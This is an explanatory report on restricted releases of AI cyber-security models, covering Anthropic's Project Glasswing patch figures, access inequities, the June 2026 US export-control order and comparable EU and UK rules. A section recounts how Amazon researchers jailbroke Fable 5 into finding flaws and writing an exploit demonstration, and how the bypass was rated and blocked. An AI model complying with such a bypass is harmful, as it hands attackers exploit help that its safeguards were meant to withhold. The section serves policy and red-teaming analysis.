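Garrity's harshest figure is that developers had fixed only 217 flaws after seven months. He counted them in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists a digital fingerprint of each finding and adds the details later, so that outsiders can check that the company hasn't altered the finding. The 217 are about 4 percent of the roughly 5,100 distinct flaws in the ledger that had reached maintainers. Infosecurity Magazine reported them as less than 0.5 percent of the flaws found, but they are almost 0.6 percent of the 37,966 candidates used in that comparison, most of which nobody has reviewed.

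Garrity also said that fixes had stalled, because the ledger added only 15 fixes between September and November, but the dashboard's count of patches rose by 208 over about the same period. Anthropic withholds details of each flaw until its disclosure window closes, which may explain the difference, but Garrity is right that the company's numbers are hard to reconcile. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates.

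The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, restricting Mythos gave defenders little extra time to find them, because attackers could already do so with public models. The evidence for restriction is stronger for exploits, where the models differed more.

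These criticisms apply mainly to open-source software. Companies fix their own code much faster because the people who receive the report can also change the program. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, its code-scanning product, customers used Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That is over three times as many as the open-source programme had patched by November.

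Even a high repair rate may not keep an attacker out. Suppose developers have fixed 90 percent of the exploitable flaws in a program, and an attacker's model finds ten of the original flaws at random. The chance that at least one is still open is 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If developers had fixed 99 percent, it would be about 10 percent. Most of the protection comes from the last few fixes, unless the attacker needs several flaws at once.

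A newer model can also find flaws that the previous one missed. After Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found at least 81 more in Firefox. Defenders therefore need a new head start with each generation of models, though they still benefit from earlier fixes.

The longest-lasting gain may come from removing flaws before software is released, because operators are then never exposed to them and have no patch to install. Anthropic reports that many Glasswing partners check new code with Mythos Preview before releasing it, and that models can help rewrite old programs in languages that prevent common memory errors.

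### A bank and a power company with a five-month lead

Suppose a supplier gets a restricted model on day 0, and attackers get a comparable one on day 150. The supplier makes a communications program that runs on a bank's servers and on the controllers of a power company's turbines. The supplier takes 30 days to find a serious flaw in the program, 20 to confirm it and 14 to write and test a patch. The bank installs the patch in five days. The power company can patch its controllers only when it stops the turbines, which it does once a year.

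| Event | Bank | Power company |
|---|---:|---:|
| Supplier finds the flaw | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| Supplier publishes the patch | Day 64 | Day 64 |
| Operator installs the patch | Day 69 | Day 246 on average |
| Attackers get a comparable model | Day 150 | Day 150 |
| Useful head start | 81 days | −96 days on average |

The power company's average is based on its next shutdown being equally likely to fall on any day in the year after the patch comes out. The company would patch before day 150 only if the shutdown fell within the first 86 of those 365 days, a chance of about 24 percent. Even if the supplier could publish the patch on day 0, the chance would rise only to 41 percent. Two more months of restriction would raise it about as much, but in either case the company would probably still be late.

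The bank in this example is faster than most organisations. Many companies install updates only during scheduled maintenance periods. Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026) reports that Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular expects suppliers to publish fixes faster than those periods were designed to handle. Jeff Williams of Contrast Security says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Expands Mythos Access to 150 More Organizations* that "most organizations still remediate at human speed". CyberScoop reported that three professional security bodies, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, concluded that organisations were likely to be overwhelmed in the near term.

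The patch also endangers the power company, because once it is public on day 64, attackers can use it to find the flaw without waiting for a better model. They may still be unable to write a working exploit with the models already on sale, in which case restriction helps the company. But if the supplier releases the patch sooner, it protects the bank sooner and gives attackers more time to work on the company's unpatched turbines.

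The power company therefore shouldn't base its plan on the patch. It can take the controllers off the internet, remove unnecessary remote access and watch the remaining connections without stopping a turbine or knowing which flaw attackers will find. NCSC NZ's *Frontier AI* (2026) gives similar advice, calling effective security controls the best defence while new flaws keep appearing. If these measures take the first 30 days, the company has a 120-day head start on attackers who would come through those connections.

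### Who was left out?

Anthropic's eleven launch partners were mostly large American technology and security companies, such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike. JPMorgan Chase and some of its large rivals had access to Mythos Preview within weeks, but a regional bank with a small security team had to rely on public models and its suppliers' patches. Such a bank probably needed more help than JPMorgan, which could afford to look for flaws even without the model.

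The regional bank benefited when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixed software it also used. But nobody outside the bank was likely to look for flaws in the program it had commissioned from a local contractor 15 years ago. Access matters most for such software, because fixing one organisation's program protects nobody else, and no other organisation has a reason to fix it.

Companies outside the US had less access at first. The June expansion reached more than 15 countries, and Anthropic said most of the new members provided critical infrastructure to many more countries. But according to the University of Surrey, users in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's newest models without warning later that month, after the US government imposed export controls, and regained it on 1 July. A foreign bank that relied on such a model to find flaws would have lost part of its head start.

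Thieves can move stolen cryptocurrency within minutes and usually can't be made to return it. Anthropic named no cryptocurrency company among its launch partners and didn't name the industry when it announced the June expansion, though some of the unnamed members may have been crypto companies. Crypto companies without access still benefit from fixes to browsers and operating systems, but they have to check their own wallets and trading software with whatever models they can get.

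Open-source maintainers could apply for access from the beginning, through a separate Anthropic programme. Judging by Stenberg's inbox, many of them lack time more than they lack a model. The June expansion added power and water companies, which the first group had hardly included. Its 150 new members were chosen because an attack on their code could be catastrophic. A small town's water department doesn't meet that standard, although its pumps matter greatly to residents, so it was unlikely to be included.

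### Do AI companies choose the winners?

Choosing who gets a model also affects competition between security firms. Axios points out that these firms used to compete mainly on staff, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. If two firms sell equally good protection but only one can test it with the best model, customers have a reason to leave the other, and the developer has chosen the winner without considering whose product is better. The developer also has a commercial interest in the choice, because the companies it admits may become large customers.

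Anthropic has responded by admitting more defenders, first through the June expansion and then through the October programme, which has published requirements and lets organisations apply. Applicants can now see roughly why they do or don't qualify. This leaves less room for favouritism, though Anthropic still writes the requirements and makes most of the decisions.

In August, Anthropic also began putting Mythos 5 inside other companies' security products. A hospital might use a product that runs the model in the background and returns only a suggested patch, so no one at the hospital can ask it for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) presents this as the fastest way to reach the defenders of hospitals, utilities and banks, and it probably is, since they already use such products. A hospital can also use Mythos 5 directly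 to scan its own code if it has a Claude Enterprise plan, or apply to the verification programme. But a hospital without the staff to do either will probably depend on the partners Anthropic has selected, which strengthens those partners' position.

Anthropic says it also committed up to $100 million in free credits for Mythos Preview at launch. In August it added $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. StateScoop reported that another programme offers up to $15 million in credits to American state, local, tribal and territorial governments. Smaller governments can apply for up to $100,000 each, and there may be extra places for large local bodies, including districts that run power and water systems. At $100,000 each, the money would cover 150 applicants, while the US has about 50,000 community water systems.

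Credits pay for more use of the model, which helps a utility that has staff to read the results, but they can't pay an engineer to install a patch at night or a volunteer to spend a week checking reports. At the launch, Anthropic donated $4 million in cash for open-source security, a small fraction of the value of the credits. In March, it had joined OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others in funding $12.5 million of grants to help maintainers sort through the flood of reports and fix the flaws. The Atlantic Council calls such money a genuine start and recommends building on established projects, such as Google's OSS-Fuzz, which has tested critical open-source software continuously since 2016.

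Anthropic has suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually be the best place for large projects of this kind. Such a body could give priority to small utilities that AI companies have no commercial reason to choose. It would still need models from the developers, and people who can visit the utilities and help change their equipment.

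## When and how can a government restrict access to a model?

A government can order a developer to restrict a model if a law gives it that power, or it can ask the developer to do so. The US government did both in June 2026. It used export law to make Anthropic cut off foreign users of two models, and two weeks later it asked OpenAI to limit the release of a third.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same model with different safeguards, as were the later 5.2 versions. Fable was open to everyone, while Mythos was available only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

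In a letter Anthropic received on 12 June, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The order left Americans free to use the models, but Anthropic disabled both for everyone the same day. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An account may show a payment card and an internet address, but neither reveals citizenship. Even a check that correctly identified 99 percent of foreign users would have left the company in breach of the order. If Anthropic had 10 million foreign users, 100,000 of them would still have had access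 without a licence.

Business customers made the problem harder because companies build models into their own software. A Canadian employee of an American firm might use Fable through a sales tool without knowing it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the controls could cover such indirect use. The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees.

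On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

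The Commerce Department withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 was still limited to selected US organisations at that point, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

### Is using a model an export?

Export controls require companies to get a licence before they send certain goods or technologies abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, normally publishes lists of controlled items. Lutnick instead used an "is informed" letter, which BIS can send to tell one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction.

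Such a letter can be issued quickly because few people have to agree to it. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter to Anthropic neither required nor received that review (S&P Global, 2026).

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the worry about such users a factual basis, but says that using these grounds against every foreign person, regardless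 of country or purpose, is unprecedented.

It is also unclear whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. When a user in Toronto sends Fable a question, the model's files stay where they are and the user receives only an answer. BIS said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress is considering a bill that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think BIS doesn't already have that power.

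Under a separate rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the rule applies only if the technology is "released," and that nothing is released to someone who never sees the model's files or source code.

The government could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's skills through its answers, so access amounts to release. This argument is serious, given how many exchanges Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of collecting. In response, the essay points to the export rules for software, which exempt a program's machine-readable form from deemed exports even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. A court might still treat AI models differently, because distillation can be automated on a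 very large scale.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's authority. The department withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may never rule on that argument. An "is informed" letter is effective even if its legal basis is weak, because a company that ignores it risks prosecution while it waits for a ruling.

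### How serious was the jailbreak?

Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, but the administration said publicly that it feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Its concern followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards through prompting. The model identified several software flaws and, for one of them, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit it. Axios reported that the administration thought Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

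Anthropic disputed the danger the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak that essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known.

The company later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

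Mayer Brown's more alarming account, which relies on press reports, describes a bypass that gave access to skills such as finding zero-days and writing working exploits. Neither Amazon's report nor a government assessment of it seems to be public, so outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers no help they couldn't have got elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the risk from the bypass, because a trick that gets a model to do a harmless task its filters should block might also work for a dangerous task, where Fable could give far more help than Haiku.

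Anthropic replies that it had deliberately set its filters to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the jailbreak only got requests within this margin past the filters. Testers could check this by running Fable with the jailbreak on the 18 Firefox flaws from Anthropic's exploit tests. If it exploited about two of them, as Opus 4.8 did, Anthropic would probably be right that the jailbreak was minor. If it exploited eight, as Mythos Preview did, the government would have had good reason to act. Neither side seems to have published such a test.

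Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested the versions of Fable's safeguards from before and after the shutdown and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, it is awkward for the government, because the earlier version was in place when Lutnick sent the letter. But only Anthropic's summary of their conclusion is public, and strong safeguards can still have a serious weakness.

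Kessler told the House committee that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks. When lawmakers asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Both sides therefore rely on the same testers, whose findings outsiders can't read.

### What ended the dispute?

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would stop others. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

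Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. He could reimpose them if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, technical staff to work with its testers, and computing power for tests. Fixing one jailbreak would have addressed the government's stated concern, but the government gained much more than that from the order.

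Anthropic is also drafting a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four questions:

- How much further does it take an attacker than existing tools do?
- How many kinds of attack does it work for?
- How much effort does it take to turn into an attack?
- How easily can someone find out about it?

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two questions. It might score high on the third, because asking a model to fix flaws in code takes little skill. Anthropic and the government could therefore agree on every score and still disagree about whether to shut a model down, unless they had decided in advance how much each question counts.

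### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had signed an order with a gentler process. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of models' cyber skills. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

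A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order also tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. A joint government and industry clearinghouse is to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. Restriction alone doesn't help a small utility with repairs, which it needs more than it needs officials to review a model.

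The process is voluntary, and the section that creates it states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model. This limit did not prevent the letter to Anthropic, because Lutnick relied on export law.

### The request to OpenAI

On 25 June, the press reported that the two White House offices responsible for cyber security and for science and technology had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI had rated the model High rather than Critical.

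OpenAI agreed and planned to start with 20 partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI described the process as sharing names and receiving feedback. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this kind of process the long-term default, saying it keeps the best tools from defenders and foreign partners.

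After CAISI tested the model further, OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had approved the release. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models.

The official was right about the law, but OpenAI had a strong reason to agree because it had just seen the government force a competitor's best models off the market. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the path in the executive order. A company that refuses a voluntary review therefore risks a binding order.

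### What has happened to the US framework since?

The White House finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Sources told Axios that the framework covers advanced closed models and exempts open ones, according to The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026). If so, the review doesn't cover the cheap Chinese models that attackers used in several of the year's best-documented campaigns, though Washington has little power over their developers.

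Keeping the rules secret may also favour large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that big developers have read the rules while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. A small company that can't see the rules can't prepare for a review or argue for an exemption.

On 29 September, six large technology companies signed another voluntary agreement with the White House, the Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside audits (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). They later agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

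The government's own testing center, CAISI, is short of money and leadership. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI had a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent head, and had stopped publishing its research. Officials had also asked it to report informally to the White House. That may give CAISI more influence, but makes it harder for outsiders to trust that its findings are independent.

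### How do the EU and the UK differ?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents and test a model itself, or appoint independent experts to test it. If the tests raise a serious and well-founded concern about large-scale harm, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

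The Act doesn't require approval before release. Its strictest duties apply to the most capable models, and it presumes that a model is one if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) considers such a figure useful for deciding which models to examine but a poor measure of danger, because later training can add skills with little extra computing.

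The Commission must hear a developer before fining it, and the EU's courts can review the fine. These protections make arbitrary decisions less likely, but they take time. The powers are so new that nobody knows how quickly the Commission could act if attackers were already using a jailbreak.

The UK relies on developers to let AISI test their models. No British law requires them to hand over a model before release or lets AISI block the release, so a developer that expected an embarrassing result could decline. The arrangement has still produced a lot of evidence. According to Anthropic, AISI took part in testing Fable's safeguards before the launch, and AISI has published the best independent results on whole-network attacks. It also has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart.

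| Measure | Legal force | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| US export control letter | Binding, on disputed legal grounds | Criminal and civil penalties |
| Review under the June executive order | Voluntary | No penalty in the order, but an export control letter could follow |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | Voluntary | No announced penalty, but an export control letter could follow |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No legal penalty |
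| EU AI Act | Binding in the EU | Fines |
| AISI testing in the UK | Voluntary | AISI can't test the model before release |

### What does US control mean for foreign banks and utilities?

Lutnick's letter arrived at 10:21 pm London time on a Friday. A British bank that used Fable 5 to check its code lost access without notice, and it could not get a licence itself because the order was addressed to Anthropic. Two weeks later, the US government let selected organisations, all of them American, use Mythos 5 again.

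The bank could have switched to Opus 4.8, which remained available. But Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might have to check their own policies, promises to customers and industry rules before changing models. A bank that had to repeat its model tests might have needed most of the 18 days just to approve the replacement. A power company with one security engineer might not have had anyone free to do the work.

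An interruption like this also shortens the head start that restriction is meant to give defenders. If that head start is 150 days, an 18-day interruption uses up 12 percent of it. The loss is smaller if defenders can do most of their work with an older model.

If the US government restricts access to an American model, British and EU financial supervisors can't overrule the decision or appeal on a bank's behalf. They can require banks to plan for the loss of an important technology supplier, and they can ask a bank to show that it could do without the model for a month.

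Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and saw it as a reason for the EU to secure its own AI. A European model would remove the dependence on US decisions only if it were good enough. An open-weight model on a bank's own machines makes sense as a backup for sorting alerts and reviewing code, where a weaker model is better than none.

### Speed and secrecy, or published rules?

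Governments sometimes need to act fast. A three-month public consultation would be useless against a jailbreak that criminals had already found, and publishing detailed reasons could teach attackers the technique. The government may also have given some warning before it acted. Bove cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted.

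These are good reasons to keep technical details from the public, but not from the developer, which has to fix the problem. Anthropic says it compared the reported jailbreak with other models within hours of receiving the letter. A government that shared its evidence before acting could have had its own testers check that comparison over a weekend.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress raised the same problem in a *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had given Anthropic a chance to fix the fault, and what the company had to do to get the order lifted. They also asked whether the department had followed the public notice process that the 2018 statute requires for emerging technologies.

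Critics of the government fear favouritism more than delay. Roytburg and Nolan report that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, calls the result an informal licensing regime with no consistent rules. When officials approve customers one at a time and publish no criteria, a bank they reject can't know whether the reason was its security, its nationality or its politics. Kessler told the committee that he expected more rules on model releases but didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

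De Mooy accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable and proposes rules for it. The government would publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review but keep the tests secret. It has long taken this approach to encryption, where companies can look up which key lengths need a licence. Each review would have a time limit, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power. Developers would get written reasons and could appeal to another authority.

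Automatic release at a deadline is the riskiest part of this proposal. A testing centre with $10 million a year might not finish in time, and a dangerous model would then go on sale because the centre had too few testers. More money for testers would reduce that risk, and so would letting officials extend a review once if they told the developer what they still needed to find out.

Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set by law. Such a law could allow an emergency order that lapses after seven days unless officials give the company written evidence and an independent reviewer agrees with them. Under that rule, the Commerce Department would have had until June 19 to show that the jailbreak gave attackers more help than models already on sale did. If it had failed, customers would have regained access to both models 11 days before the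 department withdrew its order.
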